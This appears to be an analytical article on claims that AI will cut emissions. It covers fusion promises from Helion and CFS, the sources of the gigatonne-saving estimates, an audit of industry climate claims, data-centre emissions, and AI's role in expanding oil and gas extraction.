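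Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) described the aim as bringing fusion "closer to reality", which is too vague to score. The announcement could not include measurements from SPARC because Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) was still building the reactor. Commercial Fusion noted that DeepMind's role covers modelling and operation and doesn't change SPARC's core design. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in CFS since 2021 and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first commercial plant, so DeepMind is not a neutral judge of the company's prospects.

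Researchers have also done related work on real plasma without DeepMind. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to predict how a plasma behaves as operators shut it down, and to plan shutdowns in advance, in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*. One of the team works at Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS). In January 2026, CFS also described a "digital twin" of SPARC on its blog, *The Tokamak Times*. This simulated copy uses software from NVIDIA and Siemens.

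As of October 2025, CFS expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, and to show net energy gain later this decade. That would be scientific gain, since SPARC has no generator. CFS plans to produce electricity at ARC, a 400 MW plant in Virginia that it expects to connect to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Helion's dates

Altman has been involved in Helion since 2015. Fortune (2023) reported that he had invested $375 million by the time of the Microsoft deal. When he led a $500 million funding round in 2021, he said that if Helion succeeded, "we can avert climate disaster". That claim rested on fusion alone and came three years before he promised that AI would fix the climate.

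Helion's machines fire two rings of plasma at each other from opposite ends of a tube. Magnets compress the merged rings, and fusion happens within a fraction of a millisecond. The plasma then expands and pushes against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils without a steam turbine. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* explains why recovering energy this way could greatly reduce the scientific gain a plant needs. If 95% of the energy put into each pulse comes back as electricity, a scientific gain of a little over 0.05 is enough to break even.

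That result depends heavily on the 95% recovery rate. Polaris, Helion's latest prototype, can put about 50 MJ into a pulse. It would lose 2.5 MJ per pulse at 95% recovery and 7.5 MJ at 85%, and fusion would have to make up the loss. The larger figure is more than twice what NIF's 2022 shot released. Deuterium-tritium fuel makes this harder, because about 80% of its fusion energy leaves with neutrons, which don't push on the magnetic field. Helion therefore wants to run its plants on deuterium and helium-3, a fuel that would release most of its energy in charged particles but needs a temperature of about 200 million °C.

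Helion (2021) promised net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024. Helion (2023) added an agreement with Microsoft, for which it is now building a plant called Orion. The company has since restated or changed both promises several times, according to its own announcements, S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025) and Neuhauser's *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026).

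| Date of statement | Polaris | Orion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | Net electricity in 2024 | |
| May 2023 | Electricity in 2024 | Online by 2028, at least 50 MW after a one-year ramp-up |
| July 2025 | Electricity later in 2025 | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 |
| By September 2026 | Electricity from fusion, no longer "net" | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 |

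The change to the Polaris goal is the larger one. The original goal was net electricity, which means getting out more than went in. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* now sets the goal of showing that some fusion energy ended up as electricity in the machine's capacitors, however much electricity the pulse used. The company says "net" was unclear and didn't suit the prototype's commercial purpose. But the term is common in the industry, as Neuhauser points out, and Helion chose it when it was raising the money.

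The change to Orion's timetable is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 announcement already allowed a year to reach full power. Helion's later statements were less careful. In mid-2026 Nuclear Engineering International reported that Helion still aimed to deliver at least 50 MW by 2028, a date the magazine called highly improbable. That summer Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach 50 MW at full operation in 2028. Siebens said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year. It is unclear whether this includes supplying electricity. Helion has removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028.

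Polaris began operating at the end of 2024. Helion (2026) reported that it had reached 150 million °C and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, both firsts for a private company. Ryan McBride, a plasma physicist at the University of Michigan who reviewed some of the data, said they showed evidence of both. Jean Paul Allain, who runs the US Department of Energy's fusion research programme, said the results indicated "strong progress". In the announcement, Helion didn't say how much fusion energy Polaris released or claim that it generated electricity.

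Construction has also moved ahead. In June 2026 Helion received two state licences for Orion, and it says it is the first company with the approvals needed to build and operate a fusion plant (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). But a month earlier GeekWire had reported that Helion was building a test machine, less than one-eighth the size of Polaris, to settle questions about how the plasma rings form and merge. Helion needs those answers before it can finalise Orion's design.

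Helion has close ties to the AI industry, but nobody there promised that AI would make its machine work, so the outcome of these fusion promises is not evidence for or against AI. Helion did not meet its promise of net electricity in 2024. Its promise to Microsoft is not yet due. If Orion connects to the grid by the end of 2028 but supplies no power, that promise should count as partly met at best, because the 2023 deal was for electricity.

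### Would Helion's design work?

John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company, told Scientific American that firing rings of plasma together so fast and compressing them causes a "catastrophic" loss of the magnetic field that holds the plasma together (*Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*). David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replied that Slough relies on outdated one-dimensional models, and that many instabilities don't have time to grow during such a short pulse.

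Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics has a different objection, to the assumption in Helion's published case that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons. Only the nuclei fuse, but electrons take up part of the pressure the magnetic field can contain and radiate energy away, so a plasma with hot nuclei and cooler electrons needs less energy. Lackner's group calculated that ordinary collisions would heat the electrons and make the requirements "much more demanding". Helion says the pulse is over before the temperatures even out.

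The French physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he described himself as a pessimist about fusion electricity from any company.

These disputes are about speeds and temperatures, so measurements could settle them. But Helion publishes very little data on the temperatures of nuclei and electrons during a pulse, or on the share of the energy that returns to the capacitors. Troy Carter, who directs the Fusion Energy Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thinks direct recovery is a real advantage if Helion can do it, but says it is hard to judge the company's progress without more data. The lack of data does not seem to bother investors. A week after Neuhauser's report, Helion's latest funding round grew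 to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

### How soon could fusion sell power?

There is more reason for optimism about fusion as a whole than about Helion's dates. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and there are now more than 50. Stronger magnets have also improved the prospects for tokamaks. Other things equal, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power and allows a much smaller machine. CFS makes its magnets from high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in the 1980s without AI. In October 2025 it said that an independent panel, working under a US Department of Energy programme, had validated the tests of a key SPARC magnet.

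Faster simulation is the part of the optimists' case that depends on AI. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of CFS, told Axios that AI could help "on the supply side too", as well as use energy. Time on a real tokamak is scarce, and a good simulator lets physicists discard poor settings before trying them. That could plausibly shorten SPARC's experiments by months, or prevent a damaging disruption. It would help much less with the steps after SPARC. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, and expects a commercial reactor around mid-century. Carter is a little more hopeful about the pilot plant, and thinks one is feasible in the 2030s.

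The remaining problems are mostly physical. Researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus professor of engineering at UCLA, has warned that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs. Better software might help engineers design for these problems, but researchers still have to expose materials to a neutron beam and wait to see how well they last.

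The climate benefit of earlier fusion would also start small. If AI brought ARC forward by a year, and the plant ran 90% of the time and replaced average grid electricity, the extra year of operation would avoid about 1.5 million tonnes of CO2e. Avoiding one gigatonne a year would take nearly 700 plants of that size.

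## Where do the claims of gigatonne savings come from?

Most claims that AI could cut emissions by billions of tonnes a year go back to four estimates. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) produced the one that Google made famous, and PwC, another consultancy, produced one for Microsoft. The other two come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and from the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues. All four estimate what could happen if people used AI very widely, and none is a total of measured savings. The IEA built its estimate from specific uses of AI and listed the obstacles. The most quoted figure, 5 to 10% of global emissions by 2030, comes from one sentence about BCG's clients.

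### Five to ten per cent by 2030

In 2021 Degot, Duranton and colleagues, in *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, wrote on BCG's website that "in our experience with clients" AI can cut emissions by 5 to 10%. They took the world's annual emissions, which they put at about 53 GtCO2e, and multiplied:

53 × 5% ≈ 2.6 and 53 × 10% = 5.3

The result was a saving of 2.6 to 5.3 GtCO2e "if AI were applied to all emissions". They didn't say how many clients they meant, how the savings were measured, or when the world might achieve them.

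They did describe two clients, and both cut their emissions by less than 5%. A steelmaker that used AI to run its process controls cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. A "major European oil and gas company" cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. That would put the oil company's total emissions at only about 360,000 tonnes a year, so the figures probably describe a single site. If the whole world cut its emissions by 1 to 3%, as these two clients did, the saving would be 0.5 to 1.6 GtCO2e.

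Degot and colleagues attributed the steelmaker's result to efficiency improvements the company had made before it adopted AI, and they expected savings of 5 to 10% from the steel industry as a whole. That is a fair argument about steel, but "all emissions" also include methane from cattle and rice fields, and emissions from cleared forests and from hundreds of millions of old cars and boilers that have no sensors to supply an AI with data. Degot and colleagues themselves thought large companies were especially well placed to benefit because they have huge data sets.

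The claim became more impressive as people repeated it. In a 2022 version, preserved in SwissCognitive's *The power of A.I. to help mitigate and manage climate change* (2022), BCG described the savings as 5 to 10% of an organisation's carbon footprint, "if scaled globally". Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, called the 2021 article a "study", credited the savings to "currently proven" uses of AI, and added "by 2030". Google commissioned and co-wrote this report, according to BCG's *How AI Can Speed Up Climate Action*. Matias and Brandt (2023) announced it on Google's blog in *Accelerating climate action with AI* and attributed the 5 to 10% to "our new report".

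A month later, Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser, BCG's global chair, repeated the figure in a Fortune article, *AI could accelerate progress toward the world's climate goals. Here's how* (Brandt and Lesser, 2023). They introduced it with "research shows" and compared it with the annual emissions of the European Union. Ketan Joshi publicly traced the figure back to the 2021 article that same year. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Google nonetheless used it again in April 2025, in a policy roadmap aimed at the EU.

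Dannouni and colleagues cited two other sources, but neither adds much support. One was PwC's 2019 study for Microsoft, *How AI can enable a Sustainable Future*, which covered agriculture, energy, transport and water. They quoted its estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 4%, which was the top of PwC's range of 1.5 to 4% for 2030. The range came from economic modelling in which the same uses of AI also raised world economic output by 3.1 to 4.4%.

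The other was a survey by the consultancy Capgemini of companies that already used AI for climate purposes. Capgemini (2020) reported that AI had cut the companies' emissions by 13% in two years, and that they expected a 16% cut in future. The 13% is about four times what BCG's steelmaker achieved. The companies reported the figure themselves, and a firm's emissions can fall over two years for many reasons, including a drop in sales.

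Dannouni and colleagues also defined AI very broadly. They included "advanced analytics" (mathematical and statistical methods for finding patterns in data), so a company that adjusted its heating with ordinary statistics would count as an AI success. But they left out possible breakthroughs such as new battery materials and fusion, which would add further savings. They also warned that reaching the full potential would require all organisations to embrace AI.

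The promise is for 2030, so it can't be judged yet. Google estimates that Google Maps cut emissions by over 3 million tonnes in 2025 by steering drivers towards routes that burn less fuel. The bottom of the BCG range is nearly 900 times as much. The promise is only about what AI "could" do if people scaled it up, so if the savings haven't appeared by the end of 2030, Google and BCG can blame slow adoption.

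### The IEA's estimate for 2035

In April 2025 the IEA, which advises governments on energy, published a much more careful estimate. Its *AI and climate change* projects that existing uses of AI in factories, vehicles and buildings could avoid 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2035 if widely adopted. That is about 2.4% of current global greenhouse gas emissions and roughly half the low end of BCG's range, which is for 2030.

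According to the IEA, for example, improving the fuel mix in a cement kiln can make it over 2% more energy-efficient, better routes and driving can make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient, and better control of heating and cooling can cut the energy they use by around 10%. The heating and cooling figure fits the results of Luo and colleagues' trials, though those covered only chiller plants. So the savings at each site look plausible, and the main uncertainty is how many sites will adopt the tools.

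The IEA said there was "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Many companies lack the data, digital equipment or skills, and regulation and culture are also obstacles. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for example if self-driving cars drew people away from buses and trains. The IEA's full report, *Energy and AI* (2025), presents its calculation of the savings as an "exploratory approach".

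Later coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's headline figure of savings equal to around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. *AI greenwashing* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews article otherwise sceptical of such claims, changed this to up to 5% of global emissions and attributed the savings to faster innovation in areas such as battery chemistry. The IEA had excluded breakthrough discoveries from its 1.4 Gt estimate, which makes the estimate more cautious, since a better battery material would add to the savings.

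Joshi points out that staff from Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the IEA's report before publication. Google and Microsoft also contributed to the work. But the reviewers included Vlad Coroamă, who coined the term "Chronic Potentialitis", and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, a prominent critic of AI's energy use. The IEA's authors don't sound like advocates either. They wrote on the Italian energy site RiEnergia that fears of AI supercharging climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve the emissions problem.

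*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026) updated the IEA's analysis in April 2026, this time with a headline figure for energy. According to the IEA's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035 if countries overcome the barriers to adoption. That is about 3% of the energy that the world's homes, vehicles and businesses consume. If emissions fell in proportion, the savings would avoid about 1 Gt of carbon dioxide a year.

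The update also estimated one kind of rebound. If AI makes economies grow faster, it could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4%. Combined with a 3% saving, the net effect could range from a 2% cut to a 1% rise. The 2% cut is probably the less likely end of that range, because the widespread use needed for the full saving would also tend to speed up growth. The IEA notes that the extra growth would mostly come in services and in rich countries, where growth takes less energy. It also concluded that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth would.

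A year after the first report, the conditions for widespread adoption were still missing. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier. Governments responsible for more than half of the world's energy demand had no policies to promote AI in energy.

### Power, meat and cars

Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, published *Green and intelligent* with colleagues in the journal *npj Climate Action* in 2025. They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035 in three sectors. The Digital Insider's *Study finds AI can slash global carbon emissions* attributes 1.8 GtCO2e of this to running renewable power better, 0.9 to 3.0 to plant-based proteins that taste and feel more like meat, and up to 0.6 to vehicles.

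The claimed saving in the power sector is about a tenth of the sector's current global emissions and about 35 times its 2025 cut from all causes. To achieve this, operators would have to use AI very well on nearly every large grid within a decade.

The estimate for meat is the least certain, and at the top of the range it makes up more than half of the total. Livestock produce roughly 6 GtCO2e a year, so saving 3.0 Gt would mean halving those emissions by 2035. A model that predicts which proteins will have the right texture helps with the first of the five steps from prediction to avoided emissions. Food companies would then have to make the product at a price people will pay, and people would have to eat it instead of beef. Some people would switch without AI.

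Joshi describes the result from Stern and colleagues as a 36% reduction in global emissions, "towards climate goals and away from 'business as usual'". A cut that size would be about 21 GtCO2e, nearly four times the top of Stern and colleagues' range, so the 36% is presumably a share of the gap between business as usual and the climate goals.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Year | What it covers |
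| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCG | 2.6 to 5.3 GtCO2e | 2030, a date added in 2023 | All emissions, at the rate BCG reported for its clients |
| PwC for Microsoft | About 0.9 to 2.4 GtCO2e | 2030 | Agriculture, energy, transport and water |
| IEA | 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide | 2035 | Factories, vehicles and buildings, with widespread adoption |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e | 2035 | Power, meat and dairy, and vehicles |

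BCG's range and Stern's are nearly the same, but they don't confirm each other. BCG applied one percentage to all emissions, while Stern and colleagues looked at three sectors and attributed up to 3 GtCO2e of savings to a change in diet. The IEA's estimate leaves out diet because it covers only energy.

Amy Luers, who leads Microsoft's work on sustainability science, drew on two of these estimates in *Net zero needs AI*, a 2025 comment in Nature. According to Joshi, she cited Stern and the IEA to argue that AI would bring a net climate benefit and greatly speed up progress towards global climate goals. Her article is therefore not a third independent source for the savings.

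The phrase "five actions to realize its promise" in her subtitle suggests that she sees the benefit as conditional. This is the best defence of her article and of Stern's and the IEA's estimates, because a scenario doesn't have to be a forecast to show governments what they could gain by acting. The mistake is to drop the condition and then compare the full saving with the emissions that data centres already cause.

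### An audit of 154 claims

Joshi's 2026 report examines the examples companies and institutions give when they argue that AI helps the climate. In September and October 2025 he went through eight sources: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, Stern's paper, Luers's comment, three Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report. He found 154 claims that a use of AI would help cut emissions, and for each one he recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence the source cited.

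Of the 154 claims, 150 (97%) concerned narrow machine learning. The other four concerned general-purpose generative AI, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot tool helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which isn't an emissions saving. Joshi found that no consumer chatbot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. That finding carries some weight because five of the eight sources came from Microsoft or Google, which sell such tools and had good reason to include a strong example. Still, any savings from chatbots would be spread over many users and hard to measure.

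Joshi argues from this that companies are using the benefits of one technology to excuse the energy use of another. In the scenarios he cites from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as narrow machine learning in 2030. David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, has made the same complaint, saying that "we can have the former without the latter". The argument is strong for the savings achieved so far.

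The 97% figure makes the line between traditional and generative AI look sharper than it is, though. Joshi counted narrow-purpose generative models, such as a chatbot trained only on UN climate reports, as "traditional" AI. General models have also begun to do some specialist work. GPT-5, for example, sorted the superconductor literature for ElementsClaw.

Joshi also found that only 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper, and 36% cited nothing. Another 29% cited company publications, and 8% cited news media, campaign groups, other institutions or unpublished papers. Some of the IEA's references were weak. Joshi traced a claim that AI tools can prevent up to 50% of construction waste to the website of a company that sells cost estimates to builders, and found no data there. The reference for a claim that AI cut fuel use by 5% across the cruise operator Carnival's fleet led to a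 site with no named authors.

Joshi recorded what each source cited but did not check whether the claims were true, and the type of citation doesn't settle that. Gamble and Gao described DeepMind's automatic cooling system on the company's own website, and the savings were real, while the A-Lab's claim to have made dozens of new compounds appeared in Nature and did not hold up. The 26% is therefore good evidence of how carelessly companies support their claims, but much weaker evidence of how much AI saves. Joshi also doesn't report having a second person check his coding, which matters most for the type of AI, since classifying it is partly a judgement call.

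He also did not examine the models behind the gigatonne estimates, but he argues that his results cast doubt on them because many rely on the same sort of examples. His argument seems right about BCG, whose only evidence came from its clients, but it is less convincing about the IEA, whose estimate depends mainly on its assumption about adoption.

Six environmental groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., commissioned and published the audit. One of them, Climate Action Against Disinformation, announced in a press release titled *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* that 74% of the industry's claims were "unproven". The 74% is every claim outside the 26% that cited a published academic paper, so it includes claims backed by company reports, which may contain sound measurements. The word "hoax" also suggests an intent to deceive, which counting references cannot establish.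 Joshi is more careful in the body of the report, where he accepts that many of the examples include measured, real-world cuts and that AI may well have climate benefits.

Desmarais asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the IEA how they cite climate estimates, and printed no reply from any of them.

### Six million tonnes from rooftop solar

One claim in Joshi's audit is true but can give the wrong impression. Google's Solar API uses computer vision to estimate, from images of a roof, how much solar power the roof could produce. Installers use it to plan systems and prepare quotes. In its 2025 environmental report, Google estimated that US installations supported by the tool in 2024 would "help enable partners" to cut emissions by about 6 million tonnes. It added that this was about 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes emitted by running the model that year.

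Google estimates that the solar panels will save six million tonnes. How much of that the tool saves depends on how many of those panels people would have installed without it. Rooftop solar was a large business before the tool existed, and an installer without it can measure a roof by hand or buy similar software. If, to use an invented figure, 5% of the installations happened only because the tool made quotes quicker and cheaper, the tool's share would be 300,000 tonnes.

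The total also covers the whole life of the panels. Joshi places the 6 million tonnes "in 2024", but the passage he quotes in a note refers to "lifetime" emissions. If the panels last 25 years, they will save an average of 240,000 tonnes a year, and a 5% share for the tool would be 12,000 tonnes. Even these figures are uncertain, because panels avoid less carbon dioxide as the rest of the grid gets cleaner.

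Google's Solar API still almost certainly saves more emissions than it causes. If it were responsible for 5% of the installations, it would save about 300 times what its computing emitted, and it would break even at one installation in 6,000. Google worded its claim carefully, but most of the credit for the 6 million tonnes belongs to the panels and the people who paid for them.

Google could measure the tool's share by extending the service to new areas in a random order and comparing how many solar systems were installed in areas that already had it and in those still waiting. Without such a test, Google's estimates are also hard to compare with one another. Fuel-efficient routing saved an estimated 3 million tonnes in a single year, about twelve times the annual average for the solar panels, although the total given for the panels is twice as large.

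## What has AI added to emissions in the meantime?

The world's data centres, which run AI along with much else, cause about 0.2 Gt of carbon dioxide emissions a year through their electricity use, roughly 0.3% of the global total. This figure is partly estimated, but it is closer to a measurement than the other figures for AI's emissions. AI may add more by helping companies produce oil and gas, and by speeding up economic growth. In economists' models, cheaper fossil fuels add up to 1.8 Gt a year and faster growth adds 0.3°C of warming by 2100. These modelled figures come from scenarios, as do the gigatonne savings claimed for AI, and need the same scrutiny.

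### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Their use grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Each AI task is using less power over time, but more people are using AI, and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) use a lot of power. Data centres still seem likely to stay below Gates's ceiling of 6% of the world's electricity this decade.

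According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI and data centres produced roughly 0.5% of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, or about 0.19 Gt. If their electricity stayed as carbon-intensive as it was then, the IEA's projection of their electricity use would imply a little over 0.4 Gt in 2030. Cleaner grids should keep emissions below that.

New gas plants add to emissions. *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026) reports that the amount of gas-fired power in development for data centres in the United States nearly doubled in a year. Amazon is planning what would be the country's largest fossil fuel power plant to run its AI, according to *AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026). The plant could release up to about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a sixth of what all the world's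 data centres cause now.

Some figures in circulation are plainly wrong. Scotten cites an estimate that the 60 largest data centres under construction in the United States could produce 10.5 million tonnes a year, "the equivalent of 24 million cars". An American car emits between four and five tonnes a year, so either the tonnes or the cars are wrong by a factor of ten.

Making the chips, servers and buildings also causes emissions. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* projects that these emissions will approach half of AI's total by 2030, which would roughly double the electricity-only figure. Ketan Joshi (2026) calculated in *BRIEFING* that AI may already emit more over its whole lifecycle than international aviation. International flights emit more than half a gigatonne, and doubling AI's 0.2 Gt from electricity gives only 0.4 Gt, so the claim needs a high estimate for the equipment.

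Joshi also warns that if the boom continues unregulated, data centre growth would emit more in 2035 alone than electric vehicles will have avoided in the previous ten years. If an average of 200 million electric vehicles were on the road over that decade and each avoided one tonne of emissions a year, they would avoid 2 Gt in total. Data centres would need roughly 5,000 TWh to emit that much at today's average power mix, or about a sixth of the electricity the world now generates. That is five times the IEA's projection for data centres in 2030, so the warning describes what might happen if nobody intervenes and is a poor basis for a central forecast.

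### The companies' own pledges

Microsoft pledged in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. Google and Meta set net-zero goals for the same year, and Amazon set one for 2040. By the companies' own counts, Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, Amazon's were about a third above 2019, and Microsoft's were 23% above 2020. Meta's had grown too. These pledges are not yet due, but all four companies had moved further from meeting them.

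AI didn't cause all of that growth, and Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery vans. But most of the AI building boom came later. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise 75% in 2026. Jennifer Turliuk, who studies AI's climate impact and runs the company Koru Labs, told MIT Sloan that many large corporations are no longer on track for their net-zero targets and that some blame AI.

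The totals would be higher under grid-based accounting, which multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the local grid. Contract-based accounting uses the emissions of the power the company has paid for, so a company that buys enough certificates from wind and solar farms can report almost none. For its 2023 financial year, Microsoft reported about 8 million tonnes of emissions from electricity by the grid method and about 0.4 million by the contract method. It has since reported that it matched all of its 2025 electricity use with renewable energy, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. A company can match its use over a year and still run its servers on gas power every night, because surplus solar power from midday offsets the gas in the annual total.

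John Sterman, the MIT researcher behind the En-ROADS climate simulator, gives an example of how much the two methods can differ. A technology company recently claimed that a new AI data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant didn't increase its output, so other plants had to replace the power its former customers lost. If the data centre used 500 megawatts (a hypothetical figure) and gas plants filled the gap, they would emit roughly 1.8 million tonnes a year, while the company's contract-based accounts would show zero.

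Power contracts can cut emissions when they lead to a new wind farm or reactor. Microsoft says it prioritises adding new carbon-free electricity to the grids where it operates. But it has also agreed to buy power for 20 years from a large gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft's data centres in Texas.

### Helping to find more oil

Fossil fuel companies also use AI tools to extract fuels more cheaply or to reach fuels they could not otherwise extract. Campaigners call the emissions from these fuels "enabled emissions", and they do not appear in any technology company's accounts.

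Norway's Equinor credits AI with $130 million in savings and added value in 2025, for itself and its partners (Equinor, 2026). Software monitors more than 700 machines for signs of failure, and a planning tool found a $12 million saving that no human had considered in the expansion of one oil field. The company also uses AI to interpret seismic data, the echoes of sound waves sent into rock to look for oil. AI lets it interpret ten times as much data, and in 2025 it covered 2 million square kilometres.

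In June 2026, Equinor's technology chief, Hege Skryseth, told investors that reprocessing the company's data for the Norwegian continental shelf with "new seismic technology and AI" had led to 27 discoveries (Hofmann, 2026, *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions*). She called AI "key", but Equinor hasn't said how many discoveries it would have made with the new seismic technology alone.

The $130 million alone would hardly change how much oil anybody pumps. Equinor wants to keep its Norwegian production at around 1.2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day until 2035, and spread over that output the saving is at most 30 cents a barrel. The discoveries matter much more, because old fields run down and a company needs new ones just to keep production level. Burning 1.2 million barrels a day of oil and gas releases roughly 0.16 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres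 emit. AI is responsible for some unknown part of those emissions. It also cuts Equinor's own pollution a little by helping to prevent sudden equipment failures, which can force a platform to burn off gas.

Microsoft and ExxonMobil made a larger claim in 2019, when they said their partnership could raise Exxon's production by as much as 50,000 barrels a day, according to Atkin. If all of that oil were extra, burning it would release about 8 million tonnes a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could open up another 470 billion barrels in existing fields. Burning all of it would release about 200 Gt over many decades, which is more than three years of the world's current emissions.

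### A model of the whole energy market

When one field produces an extra barrel of oil, the price falls slightly, some other producer pumps less, and buyers use a little more, so world consumption rises by less than a full barrel. Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev estimated the overall effect with a model of the global economy and published their results in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. The Alpines left their jobs at Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign. Chepeliev works on the model at Purdue University, and Geldner is an independent researcher.

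Models of this type divide the world economy into industries that buy from one another, then adjust prices until supply matches demand in every market. The team gathered evidence on how much AI helps fossil fuel and renewable energy companies, and converted it into "productivity shocks", in which an industry produces more from the same labour and equipment. For fossil fuels, they took the gains from AI that companies reported and applied them to extraction, refining and power generation, according to Grist's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*. They adjusted the results to fit the IEA's projections for 2035.

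They then ran 64 scenarios, varying the gains in fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system from none to those from heavy use of AI. The ranges in this table come from accounts of the paper by Inside Climate News and by a Ukrainian news site, in *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*.

| Where AI raises productivity | Change in annual carbon dioxide emissions |
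| --- | --- |
| Fossil fuels only | Up 0.6 to 2.4 Gt |
| Fossil fuels and renewables at the same pace | Up 0.47 to 1.8 Gt |
| Renewables four to five times as much as fossil fuels | About no change |
| Renewables but not fossil fuels | Down |

The rise of 0.47 to 1.8 Gt is 1.2 to 4.8% of the world's carbon dioxide from energy in 2024. The first two rows explain the third. If AI helps renewables and fossil fuels at the same pace, the renewable gains cancel only 22 to 25% of the extra fossil emissions. Cancelling all of them would take four to five times as much help for renewables. Fossil fuels still supply over 80% of the world's primary energy, so a 1% improvement there applies to a much larger industry. Holly Alpine adds that permits and fragmented regulation hold renewables back, and that AI can't do much about those.

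She told Axios for *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain. That result depends on which scenarios the team ran. By the team's own break-even figure, emissions would also fall if AI helped renewables more than five times as much as fossil fuels, but the 64 scenarios presumably didn't go that far.

Many news reports also said that these emissions could be up to 13 times those of data centres. The figure of 13 applies to the first row, where AI helps only fossil fuels. With renewables included, the rise is about 2.6 to 10 times the 0.18 Gt that the comparison implies for data centres.

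### How far to trust it

The Alpines campaign against what they measured, which is a reason to check their inputs, though journal reviewers and an academic economist also worked on the paper. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved, told Wired in a story republished by Grist that the paper's conclusions seemed solid. He called it "a credible attempt" at a question nobody can yet answer for sure.

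The inputs are the weaker part. Oil companies like to tell investors that AI is making them more productive, just as technology companies like to say that it is saving the climate. Joshi's audit faulted the climate claims for resting on company publications, and a forecaster who discounts those claims should discount the oil companies' claims too. The oil industry has also used various kinds of AI for decades, so today's emissions must already include some of the effect.

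The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group in the United States, told Axios that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions. That claim covers only the emissions from producing oil and gas, while most of the carbon dioxide comes from customers burning them. Brian Janous, who once worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft and now develops data centre sites, made a better point. He expects clean technology to "win anyway" and would rather concentrate on using AI to help it. If he is right, cheaper oil will matter less each year as demand for it falls.

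The model also leaves out breakthroughs such as fusion or long-duration storage, so its estimate is too pessimistic if they arrive soon. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the team, said that there is "a lot of AI dreaming out there" and that he didn't know how anyone would model it. The model also excludes methane leaks from wells and pipelines and the electricity that data centres use, both of which would raise the total.

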